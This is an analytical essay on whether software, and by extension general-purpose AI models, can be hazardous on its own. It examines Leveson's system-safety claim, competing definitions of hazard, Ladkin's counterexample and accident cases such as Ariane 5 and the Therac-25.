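# Can software be hazardous on its own? The system-safety claim and general-purpose AI models

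## Where the claim comes from and what it says

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep complicated technical systems from killing people or doing other serious damage. It took shape in the American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s and expanded to include software around 1980, when computers began to control dangerous machinery directly. The system-safety claim, which many practitioners hold, is that a computer program is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. It becomes dangerous only when it acts together with a physical process, with people and with surroundings in which something can go wrong. Engineers developed the claim for aircraft, reactors and medical devices, where everyone knew what the software was for. AI companies now release models whose uses nobody has fixed in advance, and people dispute whether the claim holds for these models.

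### The batch reactor

In *Software Safety: Why, What, and How* (1986), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist now at MIT, described an accident at a chemical plant. A computer controlled a batch reactor, a vessel that processes one load of chemicals at a time. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and held its outputs steady. A catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The operators checked the gearbox and found that the oil level was normal. By then the reactor had overheated, a relief valve had opened and the contents had escaped into the air.

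The program had not malfunctioned. The false signal was a fault, but the reactor would have overheated even if the gearbox had really been short of oil, because the computer would have frozen the same outputs. The reactor overheated because the computer followed a general instruction at a moment when the process needed more cooling. The same instruction would probably have done no harm if there had been no fresh catalyst in the vessel.

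This plant illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A *system* is a set of parts that act together, including people and organisations where they matter. The analyst chooses the system's boundary, and a sensible one here includes the reactor, the cooling circuit, the sensors, the computer and the operators. The control program is a *component* of that system. The *environment* is everything outside the boundary that affects the outcome, such as the wind and the people living downwind. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that observes a process and acts on it to reach a goal, so both the computer and the operators were controllers. A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as death, injury, financial ruin or environmental damage, and an *accident* is an event that causes a loss.

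A *hazard* is, roughly, an earlier state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable enough. The reactor was in such a state once it held fresh catalyst and too little cooling water, before anything had escaped and whether or not anyone stood nearby. Many general safety standards instead use the word for a potential source of harm, and part of the later dispute depends on this difference. If hazards are states of whole systems, a program cannot be one. Leveson drew this conclusion in 1986, writing that "the software itself is not 'unsafe'".

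### Four decades of restatement

The idea soon reached NASA. James Uber, a civil engineer on a summer fellowship at the Marshall Space Flight Center, opened *Software System Safety* (1988) with the statement that "software itself is not hazardous" and immediately added that software can create hazards through the hardware it connects to. Yet by the first page of the introduction he was writing about "software hazards". The slip is understandable, since engineers need a short name for hazards to which software contributes.

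Uber's main example was the fault that delayed the Space Shuttle's first orbital flight on 10 April 1981. Four of the Shuttle's five general-purpose computers ran the same flight program, and the fifth ran a backup of separate design. Twenty minutes before the scheduled launch, the backup would not start. The fault was in the primary program, where programmers had raised a constant about a year earlier to deal with an unrelated problem. The new value made it possible for some of the program's processes to fall out of step with others. The backup checked the primary's data for consistency, correctly rejected the mistimed data and did not start. Uber traced much of the trouble to a basic difference in how the two programs scheduled their work.

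By 1995 Leveson had given the claim a theoretical basis. Her short column *Safety as a System Property* (Leveson, 1995), in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, described safety as an *emergent property*, meaning that it belongs to the interacting whole and cannot be determined by examining the parts separately. She compared it to the shape of an apple, which the cells may eventually explain but which has no meaning at the level of a cell. Her wording was stronger than in 1986. She wrote that safety "does not even exist as a concept" when one looks only at a piece of software. An off-the-shelf program's good safety record in one machine therefore does not carry over to another. For example, code that had been harmless in one radiotherapy device contributed to deaths in its successor, the Therac-25.

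The same thought applies to parts that are not software. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that an inspector can learn from a single valve whether the valve is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe. The paper, which develops an argument that Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) published in *Organization Studies*, extends the point to human decisions. Before the Zeebrugge ferry accident, different people had decided on the vessel design, harbour design, cargo handling and traffic schedule, and none of them knew how their choices affected the others'.

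Leveson put the claim most bluntly in a 2020 column, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, which listed common misconceptions about software and safety. The first was that "software itself can be unsafe". She argued that a program is an abstraction and cannot catch fire or explode. It releases only bits, which some other part of the system may turn into motion, heat or radiation. The editors of a National Academies report responded in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, complaining that Leveson had misdescribed their proposals and that their report had already identified the same misconceptions, with citations to earlier sources. They did not dispute that these were misconceptions. By 2020 the claim was widely held among specialists in the field.

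The claim's current form appears in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), which recasts safety as a control problem. Every system has constraints on its behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and controllers enforce them. Each controller acts on a *process model*, its estimate of the process's current state. Accidents happen when that estimate or the rule for choosing an action is wrong. Leveson writes that software contributes to losses when it does what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. The associated analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps: naming the losses and hazards, modelling who controls what, finding the control actions that would be unsafe, and working out how each could come about.

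Her worked example is another reactor, at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, which exploded in 2014. The operators were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene to restart the plant after a maintenance stop. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, producing gas and raising the pressure. An automatic protection system then closed off the flare, where the plant burns waste gas, to keep liquid out of it, but this also trapped the gas. The relief devices could not release it fast enough. The blast and burning pellets hit two people. Every safety device had worked as designed until the vessel itself gave way. The control software was suited to normal running and gave the operators little help during a start-up. Everyone believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. Tests had shown the original version to be inert, but its composition changed over the years and nobody tested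 it again.

Leveson's notion of loss has also become very wide, and now includes mission failure and damage to a company's reputation as well as death and pollution. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 argument that software releases only bits, because a false statement can ruin a reputation without any dangerous machinery being involved. The statement still needs readers who believe it, so the program is still part of a larger system, but an argument based on physical energy cannot explain that kind of loss.

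### What the claim opposed

Leveson and her colleagues were arguing against the older habit of treating reliability as if it were safety. Reliability is the probability that a component will do what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Traditional risk assessment estimates that probability for each part and combines the results. If two valves each fail once in a thousand demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million. This calculation works for simple hardware but doesn't work for two computers running the same program, because both have the same design errors. The Shuttle's four identical copies of its software protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the shared code.

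The calculation also doesn't cover accidents in which nothing fails. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software responded to them by shutting down the engines. The legs and the software both performed correctly. Leveson (2026) writes in *Safety-III*, a white paper on healthcare, that "safety depends on context, while reliability does not." Her example is a gun that is equally reliable when someone fires it in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall.

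In her 2020 column, Leveson goes further and dismisses probabilistic estimates of safety altogether, because virtually every accident she has studied involved a system whose assessment had ruled the accident out. But she drew her sample from accident reports, which leave out systems whose assessments were right, so it cannot show how often such assessments are wrong. The objection based on shared design errors does not depend on this sample and seems stronger to me.

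The claim was also directed against certifying parts in isolation. In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) criticise certifiers for applying to software the methods that had worked for electromechanical components. Tests and proofs of correctness check a program against its requirements, but Leveson reports that in hundreds of software-related accidents she has never found one in which the requirements were correct, complete and safe and the code alone was at fault. The batch reactor's program would have passed such checks, because it met its specification.

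### Three readings

People who repeat the claim do not all assert the same thing, and Leveson's own sentences support three different theses.

On the *definitional* reading, the word "hazardous" does not apply to software alone. The 1995 line about safety not existing as a concept fits this reading. No accident or experiment could refute it, because it is about how a word is used. Its value depends on whether the definition of hazard behind it is good.

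The *evidential* reading is that, whatever the word means, nobody can judge safety by examining the software alone. This claim has stronger and weaker versions. The most careful version, in the 2020 column, is that showing each component to be safe in isolation does not establish that the whole will be safe. Examining one component might still reveal a danger, however. For example, a control program that opened valves at random would probably be unsafe in almost any plant.

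On the *practical* reading, the claim is advice about where to begin. Engineers should identify the hazards of the whole system, trace them to constraints on the behaviour of each part, and then decide on protection. The software can still contain safeguards, since Leveson's 1995 column allows protection at the level of the system, the component or both. But she rejects choosing a component's safeguards before anyone knows which hazards they must prevent.

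An engineer can accept one of these theses and reject the other. One who talks of "dangerous code" may still start every analysis from the plant, and one who finds the phrase meaningless may still put every safeguard in the program. The theses also rest on different grounds. Leveson concedes in 2020 that components can have hazards of their own, since a valve with sharp edges may cut the person handling it, but she sets such hazards aside because they have no bearing on, for example, a release of radiation. The safety of a plant is emergent with respect to its valves, yet valves can still cut people, so emergence alone cannot make "hazardous" inapplicable to software. The definitional reading also needs the premise that a program is an abstraction and so has no sharp edges or other physical features that could injure someone.

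### Why the question reaches AI models

A *foundation model*, also called a general-purpose AI model, is a large trained model that people can adapt or prompt for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. One company trains it, and many others decide how to use it. To an engineer, it resembles a component that is sold before anyone has designed the system it will be part of. Several writers have concluded that the system-safety claim applies fully to these models. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, object that current analyses examine training data or models in isolation and so miss hazards that come from interaction, and they adapt STPA to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) uses the same theory to analyse how people might lose control of such systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor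 made the claim the title of a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Yet developers test their models before release and treat some of the results as reasons to hold a model back. If safety cannot be judged without knowing the context of use, it is unclear what those tests measure. But if a model could do serious harm in nearly every realistic context of use, not knowing the context may matter much less than it did for a valve.

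## What counts as a hazard

Whether a program can be hazardous depends first on what a hazard is, and safety specialists disagree about that. Of the four definitions in wide use, two define a hazard as a condition that can arise, a third as a potential source of harm, and the fourth, used by chemical regulators, as a property of a substance.

### Four definitions

Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" which, "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions, will lead to" an accident. An aircraft flying too close to a mountain is in such a state even if all its equipment works. Leveson uses the word only for the system's state or its relation to something outside it, although people in aviation often call the mountain itself the hazard. The Eclipse Foundation, a software organisation, states in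 its guidance on STPA that the failure of an individual element is not a hazard either.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, defines a hazard more broadly, as a "potential source of harm", where harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The two main international standards bodies wrote it for committees that draft safety standards. The entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, includes "cutting hazard" and "toxic hazard" among its examples. Guide 51 has a separate term, *hazardous situation*, for circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard. Leveson's definition of a hazard falls somewhere between Guide 51's *hazard* and *hazardous situation*, because a system can be in a hazardous state, as the batch reactor was, before anyone is exposed.

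The US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), covers hardware and software from design to disposal. It defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned ...", or to a series of events, that causes death, injury or damage, as quoted in *System Safety*, an article in the online systems engineering guide SEBoK. The standard calls such an event a *mishap*. Like Leveson's definition, this one treats a hazard as a condition, but "could lead" is a much weaker requirement than Leveson's "will lead" in the worst case. The standard calls a mechanism that triggers a hazard a *causal factor*.

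Chemical regulators follow the Globally Harmonized System, or GHS, a United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals (United Nations, 2023). The European Union's version is its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging, or CLP (EPFL, 2020). Under the GHS, hazards arise principally from a substance's "intrinsic properties", such as its capacity to burn, corrode or interfere with normal biological processes. A footnote adds some other properties, including pressure, temperature and the flammability of gases formed when the substance touches water.

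### Hazard and risk

The surroundings enter the GHS through a second concept, risk, which is the likelihood of harm. The United Nations text relates the two by a simple formula:

hazard × exposure = risk

This is a rule of thumb, since the hazard categories are not quantities that can be multiplied. It means that reducing either the hazard or the exposure reduces the risk. For example, a very toxic chemical is a serious hazard, but it poses little risk if nobody can touch or breathe it.

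Medicines show the difference between hazard information and risk information. A patient takes a drug on purpose, at a dose whose risk a regulator has accepted, so the leaflet describes the risks at that dose rather than the ingredients' intrinsic hazards. Workers who handle the same drug in a factory or a lorry may need the hazard information, because their exposure is different.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The probability depends on exposure, on whether a hazardous event occurs and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Since "all products and systems include hazards", safety in the guide means reducing risk to a level that society tolerates. The guide discourages using "safe" as an adjective and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

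### The same objects under each definition

The four definitions give different verdicts on the same things.

| Object | System state | Potential source of harm | Condition that could lead to a mishap | Intrinsic property of a chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical in a sealed drum | No, while the drum holds | Yes | Yes, since the drum could leak | Yes |
| Kitchen knife | Not in a locked drawer; perhaps on a low table near a toddler | Yes | Yes, since the edge could cut someone | Out of scope |
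| Flight-control program on a disk | No | Disputed | Disputed; possibly a causal factor | Out of scope |
| Foundation model's weights on an unpowered drive | No, though careless storage might be | Disputed | Disputed | Out of scope |

Under the state definition, the hazard is the chemical's escape from the drum. But this depends on how bad an environment the analyst assumes. If the worst case includes an earthquake that would split the drum, the store is already in a hazardous state. The definition doesn't limit how bad the assumed worst case can be, which also matters for foundation models later in this report.

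Even the chemical scheme partly accounts for the container. Some substances behave as explosives in one series of tests but are not classified as explosives because of their results in another. A note in the United Nations amendments states that users should still be told about these substances' "intrinsic explosive properties", which matter especially if someone unpacks or repackages them.

The definitions disagree about the knife in the same way as they do about the drum. Sharpness is as much a property of the knife as toxicity is of a chemical, and the GHS omits sharpness only because the scheme covers substances and mixtures.

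The program is harder to classify. Under the state definition it is not a hazard, because no aircraft is flying. Under Guide 51, the answer depends on whether a program is a source of harm or only makes something else into one. Makers of medical devices have already met this problem, because their risk-management standard, ISO 14971, also defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and its examples include incorrect information from manuals or displays. According to *Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article from the medical-device consultancy Johner Institute, this example often causes confusion because information cannot harm anyone directly. If wrong information on a screen is a hazard, it is hard to explain why the program that will produce it could not be one. Under the military definition, a design error in the program might be a condition that could lead to a crash, or it might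 be a causal factor of some later condition in the aircraft.

An unpowered drive produces no outputs, but people still have to store it, and a storage arrangement is also a system. Leveson reports that the US Department of Defense requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including inadequate security. By analogy, an analyst could treat the careless storage of a powerful model's weights as a hazard. The hazard would be a state of the storage arrangement rather than of the file, which would be the same however securely it was stored.

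### Why Leveson chose states

Leveson gives a practical reason for rejecting definitions based on the potential to do harm. Almost every state of a system has that potential. An aircraft in the air could crash, so flying itself would be a hazard, and the designer of an air traffic control system cannot eliminate it by keeping every aircraft on the ground. She therefore limits hazards to states that the system should never be in, not states it must normally be in to do its job. For air traffic control, the hazard is two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation, which designers can prevent while still letting aircraft fly.

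She chooses the system's boundary with the same concern in mind. She calls the choice arbitrary, since an analyst may draw the boundary anywhere, but recommends including the conditions that the designer has some control over. The designers of a chemical plant can control whether chemicals escape, but not the wind or whether people move closer to the plant over the years, so she defines their hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. Someone analysing the plant and the town together would find more hazards and more ways to control them, such as zoning laws and evacuation plans. In her view, no list of hazards is right or wrong, and what matters is which hazards the stakeholders agree to avoid.

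This makes what counts as a hazard depend partly on design decisions, which suits engineers who are building something but is less useful to a warehouse worker who wants to know what is in a drum that has just arrived from another country. The GHS is meant for transport workers, consumers and emergency crews, who may encounter a chemical in settings its manufacturer never saw, so its hazard descriptions have to stay with the substance from one setting to the next.

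Leveson uses the example of an automatic door to argue that hazards depend on context, so analysts must start from the larger system. In a building, the door should open whenever somebody requests it, because a fire might trap people inside. On a train, a door that followed the same rule could let passengers fall onto the track. Yet she also identifies one hazard of the door considered alone, that it may close on someone, and regards this as relevant "in any environment". This hazard still depends on some context, because it assumes that people walk through the door, but that assumption is so general that analysts don't need to know which building or train the door is for.

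Writers on AI have borrowed from both traditions. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Leveson's definition and discusses software that predicts where crimes will occur. If the system is defined as the model alone, it contains only data and predictions. Dobbe recommends including the police practices that supply the data and use the predictions, so that the analysis covers institutional discrimination.

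Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, instead recommends the military standard as a basis and defines hazards as conditions that can result in a system producing harm. One example is a language model generating biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. Khlaaf rates its risk as critical in severity, with a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. The hazard in this example is the model's behavior, and the people it might injure or incite appear only in the severity estimate. The model still has to be running to generate the text.

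### Ladkin's counterexample

People in the field have criticized the state definition for almost as long as engineers have used it. Ladkin (1998) examined the version in Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*, which defines a hazard as a state that, combined with other conditions in the environment, "will lead inevitably to an accident". He constructed a tiny system in which, by that definition, accidents can happen without a preceding hazard.

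His example has three abstract objects, like dials marked 1, 2 and 3. Each dial can move from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, but never back. Only one moves at a time, and every possible move is equally likely. The first two dials are the system, and both start at 1. The third is the system's environment, and is equally likely to start at 1, 2 or 3. A loss occurs if the dials ever read 1-2-3.

The system is in a hazardous state when its own two dials read 1-2, since the environment can then cause a loss by moving to 3. The starting state, 1-1, is not hazardous. Even if the third dial is already at 3, the first dial may move next, and after that no loss is possible. But the second dial may move instead, and then the loss happens at once, with no hazardous state before it. Adding up the paths gives the probability of each route:

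P(loss) = P(through a hazard) + P(with no prior hazard) = 5/81 + 13/54 = 49/162 ≈ 0.30

About four-fifths of the risk comes from the route that does not pass through the hazard. An analyst who calculated risk only from hazardous states would get about 0.06.

Ladkin also argued that no sensible arithmetic could produce even the 5/81. The probability of reaching the hazardous state is 7/27, so the probability of an accident from there would have to be 5/21, and he held that no likelihood in the system could have that denominator. This part of his argument fails because 5/21 is the conditional probability of an accident once the hazardous state has occurred, averaged over the different ways of entering it. The accidents that no hazard precedes are still a problem for the definition.

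The problem remains if a hazard only has to make an accident unacceptably likely. If the threshold is low, the starting state and every later state are hazards until an accident is impossible. If it is high, some accidents still have no hazard before them. Under an older military wording, a hazard is a prerequisite of a mishap, so the hazards are the readings 1-1-3 and 1-2-2, which come immediately before a loss. But those readings include the environment's dial, so they are not states of the system alone. The current wording, "could lead to", would cover every possible starting position, which is the result Leveson wanted to avoid.

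The counterexample is a bigger problem for calculating risk than for using hazards in design. Every loss requires the system's dials to read 1-2, so a design that prevented this combination would prevent every loss. But the system's goal is 1-3, and it must pass through 1-2 to get there. This makes 1-2 a hazard under the formal definition but not under Leveson's practical rule, which excludes states that the system needs for its mission. Ladkin regarded the need to pass through 1-2 as incidental to his example, but real systems can have a similar need, as when an aircraft must fly close to the ground to land.

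Ladkin called the foundations of the field "logically unsatisfactory", but he considered Leveson's definition an appropriate refinement of the alternatives and did not recommend abandoning it. He also pointed out that it differs from ordinary usage. Drivers use "hazard" for conditions of the environment, such as a pothole or a child running after a ball, while Leveson's definition would apply to the state of the car, such as its speed. Analysts have to consider both, and Ladkin thought that choosing which to call a hazard was only a matter of labelling. His later textbook chapter, *What is System Safety?*, defines a hazard more loosely as a set of circumstances that precedes an accident, and he accepts there that analysts have some choice about which circumstances to count.

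### Keys, locks and poisons

Being a "potential source of harm" is what philosophers call a *disposition*, a property concerning what a thing would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they arise. A glass is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. For the same reason, it makes sense to call a knife in a drawer dangerous.

A disposition is *intrinsic* if a perfect duplicate of the object would have it too, whatever its surroundings. According to Seungbae Park's *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (2017), many philosophers have thought that all dispositions are intrinsic, including Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis. Jennifer McKitrick disagreed in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). One of her examples was a key, which loses its power to open a particular door if someone changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. A perfect duplicate of the key could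 therefore lack a power that the original has, which makes the power *extrinsic*. Similarly, a town can become less vulnerable because an enemy has disarmed.

An opponent can answer that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain shape, which every duplicate shares and the key keeps when the lock changes. On this account, the power to open one particular door is just that general disposition plus a fact about the door. Park rejects McKitrick's definition in favour of a simpler one, on which an object has a disposition if it would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), allowed that two things can have paired dispositions to produce a result jointly. For example, the key is disposed to turn the lock, and the lock is disposed to turn with the key.

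A chemical's toxicity can be intrinsic even though it takes a body to reveal it, because an exact duplicate of the chemical would poison a person no matter which warehouse it came from. Toxicity is like a key's disposition to open locks of a certain shape. A program's power to crash an aircraft is more like a key's power to open one particular door, which also depends on the lock fitted to that door. Identical copies of a program can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another, like the code that the Therac-25 inherited. The copies share a disposition to turn given inputs into given outputs, but whether those outputs injure anyone depends on what the program is connected to.

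The key's power depends on its surroundings, yet people correctly say that this key opens the front door. If hazardousness is like that power, they can also correctly say that a program is hazardous in a certain aircraft. Without any indication of the aircraft, the statement is incomplete but not meaningless. One common argument for the system-safety claim concludes that a program cannot itself be hazardous because harm depends on the surroundings, but on this comparison the conclusion does not follow. The comparison also supports Leveson, because nobody can find out which doors a key opens by studying only the key.

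### What the choice of definition settles

The definitional reading of the claim is correct for a program on a disk if a hazard is a state of a whole system, since a file is not a state of an aircraft or a reactor. That reading is doubtful at best if a hazard is a potential source of harm, because Guide 51 attributes hazards to every product. Two engineers who agree about everything that could happen to an aircraft may therefore still disagree about whether its code can be hazardous, because they define "hazard" differently.

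Leveson's definition only partly supports the definitional reading, because she allows the system boundary to be drawn anywhere and regards every system as part of a larger one. An analyst could treat a running program as the system and the aircraft as its environment. A program commanding a steep dive would then be in a state that leads to a crash when the environment is bad enough. The 1995 wording that Ladkin quotes even refers to conditions "of a system (or an object)". Leveson's definition alone does not exclude such cases, so she also needs her practical advice about where to draw the boundary. That advice works well for an aircraft manufacturer, which controls both the program and the aircraft, but a company that makes only the program might follow it and draw the boundary around the program. Her answer is that somebody should analyse the larger system first and pass the resulting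 safety requirements to the makers of its parts. This assumes that the larger system has a designer.

Other questions have the same answer however "hazard" is defined. Engineers can investigate whether a program would put a particular aircraft into a dive, how many other aircraft it would affect the same way, and how much of this they could have discovered before installing it.

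## The argument for the claim, premise by premise

Anyone who defines a hazard as a state of a whole system has already ruled out hazardous software, so the definition cannot also serve as an argument for the system-safety claim. The engineers who hold the claim do have arguments, which concern how accidents happen. These are spread over several decades of papers, but together they come to four premises:

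1. Harm requires physical energy or a harmful substance, and software has neither.
2. The same software can be safe in one system and deadly in another.
3. Accidents happen even when every component works as specified, so safety is an emergent property of the whole system.
4. Engineers can trace a system's hazards down to the behaviour of its components, but they cannot show that a system is safe by showing that each component is.

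The conclusion is that software, considered separately from the system and environment it works in, cannot be hazardous. Only the premise about energy is specific to software. The others apply equally to a valve or a pilot, so if the energy premise fails, the argument no longer provides a reason to treat software as a special case.

### Energy and information

McDermid (2002) sets out the energy premise clearly in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, a tutorial paper from the University of York. McDermid argues that damage to life, property or the environment can arise either from an uncontrolled or unintended transfer of energy or from a failure to contain harmful materials such as toxins. Software is not a harmful substance and does not have high energy, so it "cannot be safe or unsafe of itself". This reasoning fits the batch reactor, where heat and chemicals did the damage and the computer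 only set the flows, but it fits less well when the damage comes from what people believe or decide.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe reports that many of them ran up large debts and had to sell their homes or cars, and that some of the consequences were divorces and suicides. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that officials had used a risk classification system, and according to Dobbe the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. The software produced a classification and officials with the power to demand money acted on it, without anything overheating or leaking. Pointing out that people used energy to type the letters and carry the furniture out of the houses would not save the energy premise, because every human activity uses some energy, so this would not distinguish software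 from anything else.

A better reply for defenders of the claim is that losses need not be physical and that the officials and their rules are part of the system. Leveson already accepts the point about losses. Leveson's 2019 slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, list legal entanglements and delayed product launches among the losses that safety covers.

Dobbe develops the point about officials by describing a controller without a process model. The Dutch system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions about families. It had no safeguards and no representation of what a false accusation would do to a household. Dobbe argues that if the analysis had covered the effects on families' finances and health, it would have led to a constraint against unjustified accusations. Under Dutch law, that constraint would have included proper ways for families to contest a decision.

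This reply protects the conclusion, because a classification that no official acts on ruins nobody, but it requires giving up the energy premise. If a loss can be financial and can come about through officials' decisions, then software's lack of energy is no reason to think it cannot be hazardous. That leaves the weaker premise that software does harm only through other things that act on its outputs. This is true, but a poison also does harm only through a body that absorbs it. The energy premise was supposed to establish a difference in kind between a program and a drum of poison, but the weaker premise establishes only a difference of degree, in how many other things must be in place and how much they vary from one setting to another.

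Leveson had seen this difficulty well before she argued in 2020 that software releases only bits. Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) criticises the common accident models for assuming that accidents come from an uncontrolled release of energy. It lists lost or incorrect information as a new type of hazard, which can lead to physical, scientific or financial losses. Even in 2020, she claimed only that physical harm *usually* requires physical energy. The energy premise is a reasonable generalisation about reactors and aircraft, but it can't support a claim about all software.

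### The same software in two rockets

The premise that software can be safe in one system and deadly in another rests mainly on two well-documented cases. In the first, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the unit almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

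One function of its software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let this function run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, they could restart it without a realignment lasting 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that had worked well.

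The alignment function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this number from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The engineers knew that such conversions could fail and had found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to stay within the computer's workload limit of 80 per cent. They reasoned that the unprotected values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The reasoning held for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

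About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large to convert. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The active unit was running identical software and did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket veered so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart. By the Board's timings, the alignment function would have switched off about ten seconds later.

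In Leveson's interpretation, the software was perfectly safe in Ariane 4, and the whole system was unsafe in Ariane 5. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software". Leveson and the Board agree about the events but disagree about what to call unsafe.

The case shows that a program's good record in one rocket is little evidence of how it will perform in the next, but also that engineers can learn a lot from the program alone. Years before Ariane 5 flew, they had worked out which variables could stop the computer. They could not have learned from the code whether any rocket would exceed the limit, but they could have written the limit down. The Board wanted to require a statement of such limits for every mission-critical device, and thought that one would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. The limit is a fact about the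 component, because the unit shuts down if this number exceeds 32,767, whichever rocket carries it.

### The same error in two radiotherapy machines

The other case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook, X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times greater than electron treatment did, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each type of treatment. The basic hazard of such machines is that the turntable is in the wrong position and a beam at X-ray strength reaches the patient without the filter in its path.

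*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a radiation therapy machine gave two patients fatal overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. In the first accident, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up to change it to "e" for electron, and quickly pressed return through the remaining fields. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, during which the program was meant to check for changes to the prescription. But after setting the first magnet, the program cleared the flag that triggered this check, so it missed any later correction. One part of the program had set the beam for X-rays, and another then positioned the turntable for electrons. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later.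 Three weeks after the first accident, the same error gave another patient a fatal overdose.

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that the centre's Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it, and then ran without trouble for months. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, and some sequences of edits triggered the error. Nobody was hurt, because independent hardware circuits monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on. The Therac-25's designers had replaced many of the traditional hardware interlocks with software checks.

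Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes from this that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. But the two machines ran different programs that shared some routines and an error, so the comparison is looser than the one between the two rockets. The error was harmless on the Therac-20 because engineers had built in protection against the beam coming on in the wrong conditions, and that protection worked. The error resembled the toxic chemical in a sealed drum, which hurts nobody while the drum holds. When Borger reported his finding, the US Food and Drug Administration notified Therac-20 users, although the error had injured none of their patients. The notification makes more sense if the error was a danger that other parts of the machine were holding in check than if it had no bearing on safety until somebody removed the interlocks.

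Leveson's example of a gun, which is equally reliable in a desert and in a shopping mall, is a good argument against treating reliability as safety, but it raises the same difficulty. Most people consider a gun dangerous wherever it is and expect its owner to lock it away even when nobody intends to fire it. If a thing whose danger depends on its surroundings could not be hazardous by itself, then neither could a gun. Leveson could accept this, since on her definition the hazard would be something like a loaded gun pointing at people. Calling a program dangerous would then be the same harmless mistake as calling a gun dangerous.

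### Accidents without failures

The error in the Therac machines was a fault in the code. Other accidents involve no fault of this kind in any component, as with the batch reactor and the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, add several more:

- A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. This is what happens to a car on a ferry. The rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them.
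- A US Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The software could substitute a different missile if the selected one was badly positioned. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile.
- A Tupolev aircraft landed so softly in Moscow in 2012, in a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying, a precaution against using them in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to work and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

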